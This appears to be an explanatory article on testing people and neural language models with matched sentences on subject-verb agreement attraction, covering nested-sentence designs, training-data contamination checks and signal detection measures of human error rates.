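# Comparing humans and neural language models on the same psycholinguistic tests: matched sentence designs, error rates and what they can show

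## Why the same sentences are given to people and to language models

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people produce and understand language. One of its basic methods is to write sentences that are identical except for one or two features, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and record where people slow down or make mistakes. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have run the same kind of experiment on neural language models, the networks behind today's chatbots. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers construct sentences that test one piece of grammatical knowledge, feed them to the network, and compare its responses across the versions of each sentence.

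Researchers give the same sentences to people and language models for two reasons. First, nobody writes grammar rules into a language model, so researchers have to test it to find out what grammar it has learned. Second, theories of human sentence processing tend to cover one group of findings each, whereas a language model can process any sentence. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, therefore use such models to derive predictions for many human experiments at once, though those predictions may be wrong.

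### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next word of a text. After "the children went outside to", a good model gives "play" a high probability and "thermostat" a tiny one. Multiplying these word-by-word probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given": the last term is the probability of the final word given all the words before it.

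The network starts with random weights, the numbers that govern its arithmetic. During training, it predicts the next word at each point in a large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The text has no labels for subjects or verbs, so any grammar the network learns comes from this training and from its architecture, the way its parts connect.

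The two relevant architectures are the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the transformer. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary, a list of numbers, after each word. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, call this summary a bottleneck because the network cannot go back to its earlier states. If it matters ten words later whether a subject was singular or plural, the summary must still contain that information. Learned gates control how much of the memory each new word overwrites. A transformer, the architecture of current language models, does not have this bottleneck. Its attention mechanism gives each word direct access to the earlier words, with learned weights that determine how much each one counts.

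LSTMs and transformers differ greatly. Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, compares the difference to that between rival families of grammatical theory, and complains that researchers switched to transformers because they did better in applications, with hardly any linguistic argument for the change. Baroni thinks transformers' ability to process huge stretches of text in parallel makes them, if anything, less plausible as models of a human reader. A finding about one architecture needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

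### Agreement depends on structure

In English, a present-tense verb is singular or plural to match its subject ("the key is", "the keys are"), which is called subject-verb agreement. Matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the right form when the subject is directly before the verb, but it can fail when another noun comes between them. In "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb is singular even though "cabinets" is plural, because "key" is the head of the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets".

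There is no limit to how much material can come between a subject and its verb. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, starts with "the students submit a final project" and inserts phrases mentioning a program, a department and a colleague between "students" and "submit". All three nouns are singular and closer to the verb than "students" is, but the verb stays plural. A rule such as "agree with the nearest noun" fails here, and so does any method that looks back over a fixed number of words.

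Subject-verb agreement is a useful test largely because a correct answer requires some way of finding the subject, which depends on sentence structure, yet the answer is just a choice between two verb forms that differ only in number. The rule also has few exceptions (collective nouns such as "committee" are one). A researcher can stop a sentence just before the verb, ask a person to continue it, and check which of "is" and "are" a model gives the higher probability. Later experiments make the task harder by nesting one subject-verb pair inside another.

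### "The key to the cabinets"

People know that a verb should agree with its subject in number, but they sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are", and far more often than "the key to the cabinet are". Linguists call a noun like "cabinets" an attractor because it can lead speakers to use the wrong verb form. Agreement attraction is the rise in errors when the attractor differs in number from the subject.

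Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, studied the phenomenon in the laboratory. Forty students at Michigan State University listened to recorded sentence beginnings, repeated each one as fast as they could and finished the sentence however they liked. Each student heard 32 critical beginnings, mixed with simpler ones. Every critical beginning had versions with all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, and also a short and a long form, so some students heard about "the key to the cabinets" and others about "the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets".

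The 1,280 responses contained 63 agreement errors, and 57 of those followed beginnings whose two nouns differed in number. Of these 57, fifty came after a singular subject with a plural second noun, and only seven after a plural subject with a singular one.

Bock and Miller included the long versions to test a suggestion the linguist Otto Jespersen made in 1924. He thought that when the verb comes long after the subject, the speaker may have no mental energy left to remember whether the subject was singular or plural. If so, the long versions should have produced more agreement errors than the short ones. When the two nouns differed in number, the short versions produced 28 errors and the long ones 29. Students more often failed to repeat the long beginnings correctly, but length did not make attraction worse. In further experiments, Bock and Miller varied whether the second noun named something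 animate, as typical subjects do, and that made no difference to the errors either.

### Why the pattern says more than the average

Such experiments assume that errors are more frequent where processing is harder. If so, the conditions that raise the error rate show what makes the task hard, which limits the possible explanations of how people do it. The figures in this table are invented to show what researchers look for.

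| Invented error rates | Both nouns have the same number | The nouns differ in number |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | 2% ("the key to the cabinet") | 18% ("the key to the cabinets") |
| Plural subject | 4% ("the keys to the cabinets") | 8% ("the keys to the cabinet") |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across the levels of the other. The left column averages 3% and the right column 13%, so a mismatch in number between the nouns has a main effect of 10 percentage points. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The mismatch adds 16 points with a singular subject but only 4 with a plural subject, so the 10-point main effect alone doesn't describe either row correctly. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 12 points.

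Now suppose a network had error rates of 3% and 13% in both rows. Its overall average would be 8% and its main effect of mismatch would be 10 points, as in the table, but it would have no interaction. The network would lack whatever makes singular subjects so error-prone in the table, and comparing averages could not reveal that. The interaction is steeper in Bock and Miller's real data than in the invented table. Mismatch raised the number of errors from 2 to 50 with singular subjects and from 4 to 7 with plural ones.

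Looking at differences between conditions also helps with errors that have nothing to do with agreement. People press the wrong key or stop listening. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, found human error rates of around 7% even without an attractor, put these down to lapses of attention, and did not try to reproduce them in a network. Lapses should strike all conditions about equally, so they mostly cancel when one condition is subtracted from another. (Mostly: a tired participant may well lapse more on a difficult sentence.)

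Averages can mislead about models too. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small transformers through training and scored each type of sentence separately. Early on, the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" almost regardless of the subject, so they were nearly always right with singular subjects and wrong with plural ones. Averaged together, these results look like guessing, even though the behaviour was systematic.

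### How the test reached neural networks

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) brought the agreement test to modern networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. Their results are out of date as a measure of what networks can do, but most later work builds on their design. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off before a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM on about a tenth of them to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

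The LSTM was wrong in only 0.83% of the test cases, but a comparison network that received only the nouns of each sentence still got about 95% right. Most English sentences are too easy to show whether a system can find the subject, so Linzen and colleagues looked at harder ones. With a singular subject, the error rate was 0.7% when the last noun before the verb was also singular and 6.5% when it was plural. With a plural subject, it was 1.4% when that noun was also plural and 5.4% when it was singular. The network thus showed attraction. Like people, it made more errors when a plural noun followed a singular subject than in the reverse case, but the difference was much smaller than the human one of fifty errors against seven. With four attractors in a row, the network was wrong 17.6% of the time.

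This LSTM had been trained to answer a single grammatical question with explicit feedback, which people never get, so it was not a language model. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next word instead, the error rate rose to 6.78% overall, and the model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with just one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction does not provide enough signal to learn agreement.

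That conclusion lasted about two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs on next-word prediction alone, in four languages, with a more careful search for good settings. Their Italian models chose the right form in 92.1% of sentences from real texts. They also built nonsense sentences by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type, which removes hints from meaning, such as the fact that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Accuracy fell only to 85.5%, and the models were not far behind Italian speakers who took the same test. In 2026, Lappin wrote that large language models exceed human performance on agreement.

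### Three different aims

Researchers give these sentences to models for at least three purposes, and much confusion comes from taking success at one for success at another.

One purpose is to find out whether a model has an ability. Answers are judged by the rules of grammar, and every error counts against the model. The 2016 and 2018 studies were of this kind, and Gulordava and colleagues included Italian speakers mainly as a benchmark. Both failure and success can be misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the old distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. A model that has the ability may still fail because of the question's format, and people often get instructions and practice trials that models do not. Linzen and Baroni suggest that when a network with known limitations does almost as well as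 people, the sentences may have been too easy to require the full human ability.

Another purpose is to predict human difficulty. Models are then judged against what people do, including their mistakes, so a model that never erred would be a poor predictor. This work needs a linking function, a rule that turns the model's probabilities into a prediction about human behaviour, such as an error rate or a reading time. Arehalli and Linzen compared LSTMs with six sets of human findings and reproduced some but not others. GPT-2, a larger transformer, made fewer errors overall, but its errors were no more human-like. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compared eleven transformers with human reading times. The match was good for phrases like "the slogan on the posters" and poor for sentences in which the attractor stands outside a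 relative clause. Von der Malsburg and Padó insist that a model has to get the whole pattern right, including the conditions in which people show no attraction. A weaker requirement seems unlikely to distinguish an explanation from a chance match.

The most ambitious purpose is to claim that people and models share a mechanism. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, come closest to attempting this directly. They started from an LSTM in which two units out of 1,300 carried the subject's grammatical number over long distances, predicted which sentences such a small mechanism would fail on, and then tested Italian speakers on those sentences. They use the network somewhat as biologists use an animal model, as a source of hypotheses about people that still need to be tested on people.

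Matching errors alone do not show that people and language models process sentences in the same way. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of language models in linguistics, reports their objection that two systems can produce the same behaviour by different procedures. Attraction is an example. Von der Malsburg and Padó hold that the best current explanation of attraction in people is how working memory stores and retrieves words. Michaelov and Arnett saw attraction appear early in their transformers' training and suggest that the models may by then have learned little more than which verb form tends to follow which noun.

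## Building a matched set of test sentences

If only a couple of units in a network can carry a subject's number over a distance, the network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. Lakretz and colleagues designed their test sentences around this prediction. Their LSTM had other units that registered number, but these switched to the number of each new noun or verb, so they could help only when no other noun came between a subject and its verb. The network should therefore make errors when both two subjects come before either of their verbs and another noun separates the inner subject from its verb. Lakretz and colleagues varied these two conditions independently, in a factorial design with four types of sentence.

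### Four types of sentence

The experiment was in Italian. The English versions below reuse the same words to make the differences easy to see.

| | Short inner dependency | Long inner dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | The son says that the girl loves the farmer. | The son says that the girl next to the father loves the farmer. |
| Nested | The son that the girl loves avoids the farmer. | The son that the girl next to the father loves avoids the farmer. |

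A dependency here is a subject and the verb that has to agree with it. In the successive sentences, "son" is followed by its verb, "says", before "girl" appears. In the nested sentences, the verb for "son" is "avoids", and the inner pair, "girl" and "loves", comes between them. "Short" and "long" describe only the distance between the two words of this inner pair. The outer subject and verb in a nested sentence are always far apart.

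The four types differ by only a few words. Up to the inner verb, "the son says that the girl" and "the son that the girl" differ by one word, and Italian has one word, "che", for both uses of "that". The long versions add the phrase "next to the father", which is three words in Italian.

The LSTM should fail on only one verb in the table, "loves" in the long nested sentence. The other sentences help identify the cause of that failure. If the network also got "loves" wrong in the long successive sentence, the extra phrase alone would be enough to cause the error. If it did just as badly in the short nested sentence, nesting alone would be enough. (Lakretz and colleagues made no firm prediction for "loves" in the short nested sentence, because they did not know how reliable the short-range units would be.) The successive sentences thus serve as a baseline. *Can Transformers Process Recursive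 Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) later tested transformers on the nested types only, so it lacks this baseline.

The baseline isn't perfect, because a nested sentence differs from a successive one in more than the number of subjects waiting for a verb. In "the son that the girl loves", "the son" is also the object of "loves", and the reader has to work that out. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) reviews evidence that people read the inner verb of such a clause more slowly than the same verb in a clause like "that loves the girl". People might therefore make more errors on nested sentences for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. Changing the nouns between singular and plural avoids much of this problem. "The son that the girl loves" and "the sons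 that the girl loves" have the same structure, so if errors rise when the two subjects differ in grammatical number, the structure alone can't be the cause.

### From 24 conditions to five trials each

Every noun in the design can be singular (S) or plural (P). Sentences with two nouns have four versions: SS, SP, PS and PP. Sentences with three nouns have eight. The design has two sentence types with two nouns and two with three, which makes 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 24 conditions.

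In a long nested sentence, the three letters show whether the outer subject, the inner subject and the noun in the added phrase are singular (S) or plural (P). An example of PSP is "the sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid the farmer". The inner verb, "loves", must be singular to match "girl", but "sons" and "fathers" are plural. In SPS, the inner subject is plural and the other two nouns are singular. Lakretz and colleagues reserve the word "attractor" for the third noun, but point out that each subject can also act as an attractor on the other subject's verb.

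The design has more cells than conditions because Lakretz and colleagues scored both verbs in nested sentences. In successive sentences, they scored only the inner verb, which they expected to be harder, to keep the experiment short for the human participants.

| Sentence type | Number conditions | Verbs scored | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short successive | 4 | inner | 4 |
| Long successive | 8 | inner | 8 |
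| Short nested | 4 | inner and outer | 8 |
| Long nested | 8 | inner and outer | 16 |
| Total | 24 | | 36 |

Each participant judged 180 sentences in which one verb had the wrong number. There were five sentences in each of 36 cells, so one person's error rate in a cell can only be a multiple of 20%. That is too coarse to estimate an individual's error rate well, so the analysis has to pool people. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen reanalysed the data and counted 55 people who completed the experiment, which makes 275 responses per cell.

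The LSTM processed 4,096 sentences of each type, or roughly 1,000 per condition for the short types and 500 for the long ones. Each person gave only five responses per condition, but together they gave 275, which is not so far from 500. The bigger difference is the source of the variation. The human responses come from 55 people who differ in skill and attention, whereas the model's all come from one network, which gives the same probabilities every time it processes the same sentence. To get something closer to a sample of participants, Lakretz and colleagues trained 19 more networks from different random starting weights.

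On the successive sentences, the LSTM made more errors when the two subjects differed in number. The increase was statistically significant, even though the error rate was close to zero either way. An effect that small would be hard to detect in people with only five trials each, so it makes more sense to compare effect sizes in people and models than to compare which effects are significant.

### Choosing the words

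Lakretz and colleagues built their sentences from a short word list: ten masculine and ten feminine nouns for people (brother, student, actress, farmer), sixteen verbs for things people do to each other (love, avoid, greet, ignore), four verbs such as "say" and "dream" for the successive sentences, and four prepositions. A program can combine these into thousands of sentences, with word frequency and length differing between conditions only by chance. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) had already automatically generated large numbers of minimally different sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

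Random sampling makes the vocabulary similar across conditions on average, while traditional human experiments often match it sentence by sentence. Von der Malsburg and Padó reused materials of this kind from an earlier reading experiment. Each set has eight sentences with the same words, covering every combination of singular or plural subject, right or wrong verb, and matching or mismatching second noun. There are 24 sets (192 sentences) for one construction and 48 sets (384 sentences) for the other. They argue that this is enough for a model, since models do not get tired or lose motivation and their responses contain less noise.

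When all the nouns in a test sentence refer to people, their meanings don't reveal which one is the verb's subject. The 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues illustrates its design with "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". Someone who ignored the grammar could still tell from the meanings of the words that the man holds the keys. In "the sons that the girl next to the fathers loves", the sons, the girl or the fathers could plausibly love someone, so only the structure of the sentence identifies the subject of "loves".

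Test sentences that mention only people are probably harder than most nested sentences people come across. According to one family of memory theories, two subjects of the same kind are easier to confuse, so a sentence should be easier when one subject is a person and the other a thing. Lakretz and colleagues note in their 2020 review that experiments support this. The harder sentences are fine for testing grammar, but their error rates don't measure how often people have trouble in ordinary reading.

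Another way to control for meaning is to use nonsense sentences, as Gulordava and colleagues did. Goldberg, in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, gave sentences of the same kind to BERT, a transformer that uses the words on both sides of a gap. BERT still did very well. However, human participants may approach the task differently when they have to judge nonsense.

The words also have to be in the model's vocabulary. The Italian LSTM has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and assigns no separate probability to a word outside it. A researcher reusing sentences from an older human experiment has to replace any missing words with listed ones that have the same grammatical number and a similar meaning. Strictly speaking, people should then read the new sentences too.

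Current transformers avoid this problem by splitting rare words into pieces, and the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the pieces to get the probability of the whole word. But splitting may make a word look less expected than it is. Von der Malsburg and Padó checked for this by removing all split words from their analysis, and their conclusions stayed the same.

### Plural attractors and the form of the verb

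PSP and SPS are mirror images, but they need not be equally difficult. A plural attractor after a singular subject causes more errors than the reverse. Bock and Miller found fifty errors in the first case and seven in the second. Linguists call this the markedness effect, because the plural is the "marked" form of the noun, the one with something added, as in "girls". Researchers have found it in English, Italian, Spanish, French and Russian. They can measure the effect with a factorial design, but the design can't remove it.

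Lakretz and colleagues wanted as many errors as possible, so their main results cover contrasts with a plural attractor, where people make more mistakes. This is a sensible choice for the human data, with five trials per person in each condition, but it complicates the comparison because the Italian LSTM has the opposite bias. On simple sentences like "the boy next to the women knows", the network chose the right verb form 98% of the time when the subject was singular and the attractor plural, and 94% of the time when the subject was plural and the attractor singular. If the same bias holds in nested sentences, the main results come from conditions that are relatively hard for people and relatively easy for the network. An appendix gives the full set of conditions, which a reader needs to compare the whole pattern.

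The direction of a model's bias may depend more on the verb than on the noun. In English, the singular verb has an ending ("knows") and the plural is the same as the bare form. "Know" also appears after "to", "I" and "you", and many bare forms are also nouns ("love", "watch"). A model could therefore prefer "know" to "knows" just because "know" is more common. Lakretz and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for working in Italian, where the plural verb has its own form ("conosce", "conoscono").

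In the 2022 study's English tests, the bias was reversed. Both the transformers and an English LSTM made more errors when the verb had to be singular, which looks just like the human markedness effect. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the models favour the unmarked verb form, which is the plural in English and the singular in Italian.

The suggestion is consistent with the opposite number biases that LSTMs of the same design show in English and Italian. In people, plural nouns attract more strongly than singular ones in both languages. An English model with a human-like bias may therefore have it for a different reason than people do, and only tests in a language like Italian can distinguish the two explanations.

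The form of the verb can't fully explain the difference between singular and plural subjects, though. Von der Malsburg and Padó used "was" and "were" in one of their experiments, and "were" is not a bare form. Across their eleven transformers, an attractor still made a wrong verb less unexpected, and this effect was about six times as large after a singular subject as after a plural one.

Languages also differ in how agreement errors are affected by nouns that look the same in different grammatical roles, which Turk and Neu (2026) discuss in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*. The German plural article is "die" for both subjects and direct objects but "den" in the dative, and German speakers make more agreement errors after an attractor with "die" than after one with "den". Similar overlaps increase attraction in English, Czech and Slovak, have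 no apparent effect in Turkish or Armenian, and seem to reduce errors in French. Nobody has a settled explanation for these differences. A comparison between Italian speakers and English models doesn't control for this factor or for the form of the verb.

### Moving the attractor instead of adding one

Adding "next to the father" to a sentence does several things at once. It lengthens the gap between subject and verb, brings in another noun, and puts that noun directly before the verb. Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, kept the length constant and moved the attractor:

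- Near the verb: "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs."
- Further away: "The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs."
- No attractor: "The writer who walks fast but rather clumsily climbs."

All three sentences have nine words and the same number of words between "writer" and "climbs". The sentence without an attractor shows how much difficulty the distance causes by itself, and comparing the other two shows whether it matters that the attractor is next to the verb. If it does, people or models may be responding partly to how often one word follows another, since "journalists climbs" is an unlikely pair.

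The near and far sentences each came in two versions, with the two nouns either matching or differing in number. The sentences without an attractor made a fifth condition. Zacharopoulos and colleagues used five sentences for each combination of condition, subject number and right or wrong verb, 100 in all (5 × 5 × 2 × 2), and no two shared five or more words. That gives more variety than a list of twenty nouns, but few examples of each condition. They also kept only sentences within a certain range of perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. They appear to have filtered the sentences with the same model they later tested, which is not ideal, because the model's predictions then affect which sentences it is tested on.

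The design has only two distances, so it can't show how attraction changes as the attractor moves gradually farther away. It also makes the task easier because "knows" agrees with "writer" and so repeats the subject's number halfway through the sentence. And because "writer" is the only subject, the nested design is still needed to test what happens when two subjects come before either of their verbs.

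### Checking the training data

A model might do well on a test because its training text contained the test sentences. Lampinen checked this for Chinchilla, a DeepMind transformer, using the long nested English sentences from the 2022 study, 512 for each of the eight number conditions. The developers collected Chinchilla's training data in 2020, before the test sentences became public, but it could still have contained similar sentences.

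Lampinen searched MassiveWeb, the web text in the training data, for any sentence that fitted the test template and used its vocabulary. The search found no matches, even for the sentence openings without their verbs. A looser search allowed any nouns and verbs in the pattern "The … that the … near the …" followed by two more words, with "behind", "before" or "beside" allowed in place of "near". It found 181 matches, and Lampinen read 50 of them.

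All 50 had a singular first noun. Forty began "The fact that the", and another six had similar openings, such as "The probability that the". Only 43 of the 50 were really nested, and at least seven of those contained clear grammatical errors, including errors of agreement. Most would also have been easy to work out from meaning. In "the fact that the man near the door shouts annoys everyone", for example, "shouts" can't go with "the fact" because facts don't shout. These sentences also differ in structure from the test sentences, since "the fact" is not the object of "shouts" in the way that "the son" is the object of "loves".

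So Chinchilla's training gave it some practice with nesting, but apparently very little with sentences like PSP, where the first noun is plural. It's hard to say how little, because even if nine of the 181 matches had a plural first noun, a random sample of 50 would miss all nine about one time in twenty. The search also covered only four prepositions and one way of starting a relative clause, and Lampinen acknowledges that a full answer would require grammatically analyzing the entire corpus. The result doesn't carry over to newer models, since their training data may include the published test sentences.

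Researchers can search a model's training data, and they can get firmer evidence by controlling that data themselves. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained several copies of BERT from scratch and found that it often chose the right verb form for subject-verb pairs that never occurred in its training. The human participants had probably had little practice with nested sentences of this kind, which are rare in writing and rarer in speech, but researchers can't check this because they can't control or search everything a person has read or heard.

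## Counting errors in human participants

Bock and Miller counted an error when a student said a verb that didn't agree with its subject, while Lakretz and colleagues counted one when a student read such a verb and failed to report it. Researchers call both agreement errors, but a person can easily make one without making the other, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

### Four tasks, four kinds of error

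When people complete a sentence aloud, an error is a verb that differs in number from the subject, such as "are" after "the key to the cabinets". Completions such as "the key to the cabinets disappeared" can't be scored as right or wrong, because English verbs other than "be" show number only in the present tense. If a participant misremembers the beginning and says "the keys to the cabinets are", that is a memory error, since the verb agrees with the subject the participant said. The remaining errors come from language production, because the speaker has to choose a verb form without having seen one. Across many such experiments, Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009), in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, report average error rates of 13% after a singular subject with a plural attractor (such as "cabinets") and 3% after a plural subject with a singular attractor.

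In violation detection, the researcher supplies the verb and asks participants to report anything wrong. The main error is missing a violation. To catch a wrong verb, readers have to remember the subject's number, check the verb against it and act on the mismatch. They may also predict the verb's number. On one account that Wagers and colleagues propose, readers search their memory for the subject only after the verb clashes with their prediction. They sometimes retrieve the wrong noun, so the mistake happens after the verb appears. Lakretz and colleagues point out that their network's errors arise one step earlier, as wrong predictions.

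In an acceptability judgment, people decide whether a whole sentence sounds like something a speaker would say. Accepting an ungrammatical sentence counts as an error, and so does rejecting a grammatical one. Wagers and colleagues showed 16 people sentences at 300 milliseconds per word and gave them two seconds to answer. People accepted 25% of the sentences with a wrong verb when there was no plural attractor, and 55% when there was one. Because people answer after reading the whole sentence, their answers can reflect much more than agreement. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, mention the plausibility of the event, word frequency and how hard the sentence is to work out. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical (it means that the horse which someone raced past the barn fell), but people may reject it because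 they can't find that reading.

For a comprehension question, an error is a wrong answer about what the sentence said. The answer depends on the reader's interpretation and memory, and people can get it right even after missing an agreement error. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* is a study of this, and its title states the result. A plural attractor can also reduce comprehension accuracy while barely changing judgments. In another experiment by Wagers and colleagues, all the critical sentences were grammatical, and accuracy on comprehension questions fell from 94.3% to 89.6% when the attractor was plural. In their judgment experiment, people accepted grammatical sentences about as often with a plural attractor (91%) as without one (93%).

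### What the Italian students did

The participants in the nested-sentence experiment were 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native speakers of Italian. They saw each sentence one word at a time in the middle of a screen. Each word appeared for 250 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 250. Students had to press a key as soon as they noticed a violation, but the sentence always continued to its end. The labels "correct" and "incorrect" appeared 1.5 seconds later on random sides of the screen, and students had up to 1.5 seconds to choose one.

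Each student did 270 trials in each of two sessions on different days, after practice and with feedback throughout. Of the 540 sentences, 180 were acceptable, 180 had one verb with the wrong number, and 180 were fillers, included to keep participants from attending only to the feature under study. Some fillers had a different grammatical problem, such as an infinitive in place of a verb. Others had an odd meaning ("the pencil says that the daughter loves the mother"), and others used similar words but made sense ("the father says that the daughter loves philosophy").

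Lakretz and colleagues calculated error rates from the 180 number violations alone. A participant who accepts "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers" has missed the violation on the inner verb, which should be "welcomes". If a participant rejects the corrected sentence, they may have objected to "welcomes" or "loves", or found something odd in the meaning, and the response doesn't show which. Lakretz and colleagues therefore report errors on acceptable sentences separately, by sentence type.

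The same uncertainty affects successful detections, although it's less obvious. A student who overlooks "welcome" but wrongly objects to "loves" also answers "incorrect", which counts as a detection. People who object more readily to correct sentences will therefore appear to catch more violations.

### Why missing half the violations is not chance

Someone who chooses between "loves" and "love" by tossing a coin will be wrong half the time. When the task is to detect violations, guessing has no fixed error rate. Participants who can't tell good sentences from bad will miss every violation if they call every sentence correct, and none if they call every sentence incorrect. A miss rate therefore depends both on how well people can distinguish the two kinds of sentence and on how willing they are to report a violation.

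Signal detection theory separates these. Engineers developed it to describe how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise, and Huang and Ferreira recommend it for judgments of sentences. In violation detection, the hit rate H is the share of violations that people report, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable sentences in which they report a violation anyway. (Huang and Ferreira define a hit the other way round, as accepting an acceptable sentence.) Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

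d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below. A person who can't tell good sentences from bad has equal hit and false-alarm rates, which gives a d′ of 0. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures reluctance to report a violation. It is positive for people who hesitate to report one and negative for people who do so readily.

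| Invented reader | Violations missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45% | 10% | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Bruno | 45% | 45% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Carla | 19% | 30% | 1.40 | −0.18 |

Anna's hit rate is 0.55, so her d′ is z(0.55) − z(0.10) = 0.13 + 1.28 = 1.41. Bruno misses as many violations as Anna, but he also objects to 45% of the acceptable sentences, so his d′ is only z(0.55) − z(0.45) ≈ 0.25. Carla is about as sensitive as Anna but misses fewer than half as many violations, because she is more willing to object. Miss rates alone would make Anna look as sensitive as Bruno and much less sensitive than Carla.

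Real data can look like Anna's. *Aptitude and experience as predictors of grammatical proficiency in adult Greek-English bilinguals* reports that participants correctly judged 86% of grammatical English sentences and 50% of ungrammatical ones. They missed half the errors, but their false alarm rate was only 14%, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.1. The study found that d′ and the percentage of correct answers were almost perfectly correlated across participants (0.97 in English), and so used the simpler percentage. But that percentage included the grammatical sentences, which a miss rate leaves out.

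This matters for one of the main claims about the Italian experiment. Lakretz and colleagues write that people did better than chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences, though only marginally (p = 0.028), while the network did worse than chance. Chance is 50% for the network, which in effect always chooses between two verb forms. Lakretz and colleagues appear to use 50% for people too, but people's chance miss rate is 100% minus their false-alarm rate. Unless the students rejected at least half of the acceptable sentences, they were further above chance than this test suggests.

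Comparing the two verbs of a nested sentence is safer. The version with a wrong inner verb and the version with a wrong outer verb have the same acceptable sentence as their baseline, so F is the same for both and drops out:

d′(outer) − d′(inner) = z(H outer) − z(H inner)

If people miss more violations on the inner verb than on the outer one, they are less sensitive to violations there, provided they apply one standard to the whole sentence. Comparing nested with successive sentences, however, requires the false-alarm rate for each type, because a long nested sentence can sound wrong even when it is correct. If that makes people more likely to answer "incorrect", the miss rate will understate how hard the sentence is.

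### The same sentences, with very different miss rates

Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, show how much a miss rate depends on the task. They had 77 students read sentences normally and answer comprehension questions after most of them. After some sentences, such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication", the students were instead asked whether anything had been wrong. They noticed only 21.7% of these agreement errors, and objected to 8.5% of the matching correct sentences. They were still paying attention, since they answered 92% of the comprehension questions correctly.

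In a second experiment, with 69 students, Staub and colleagues kept the critical sentences and added twenty sentences with obvious errors, such as "The driveway were slick". Detection rose to 35.5% and false alarms to 12.5%. The d′ calculated from these averages rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, while the criterion fell from about 1.1 to 0.8, so much of the improvement seems to come from a greater willingness to object. Staub and colleagues' own analysis supports this. Students objected more often to both kinds of sentence, with no clear evidence of a larger increase for the ungrammatical ones. Staub and colleagues also gave 28 students from the first experiment the "editor" sentence on paper, with no time limit, and 20 of them called it ungrammatical. The miss rate for this kind of sentence was 78% in the first experiment, 65% in the second and 29% on paper.

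The Italian students knew they were looking for violations, and at least half of the sentences they were given contained one. That should have made them much more likely to object to a sentence than Staub and colleagues' readers. The students' error rates show how often people miss violations when they are searching for them, which is probably less often than in ordinary reading.

Response bias also complicates theories of attraction. In Wagers and colleagues' judgment experiment, a plural attractor made ungrammatical sentences seem better but did not make grammatical ones seem worse. They took this as evidence that readers store the subject's number correctly and go wrong when retrieving it. But suppose people accept any sentence unless it seems clearly bad. An attractor could then make a grammatical sentence seem slightly worse without changing the answer, while making an ungrammatical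 sentence near the borderline seem better by the same amount would change many answers.

Two later studies suggest that bias is not the whole explanation. Hammerly, Dillon and Wagers (2019) used a measure of sensitivity that accounts for bias and still found a larger attraction effect in ungrammatical sentences. *The Grammatical Asymmetry Revisited* (Parker, 2025) reviewed more than ninety experiments and found strong support for this difference. It also argues that changing the proportion of ungrammatical fillers may alter how people retrieve words from memory. If so, researchers can't assume that such a change affects only people's willingness to reject sentences.

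### Lapses, learning and speed

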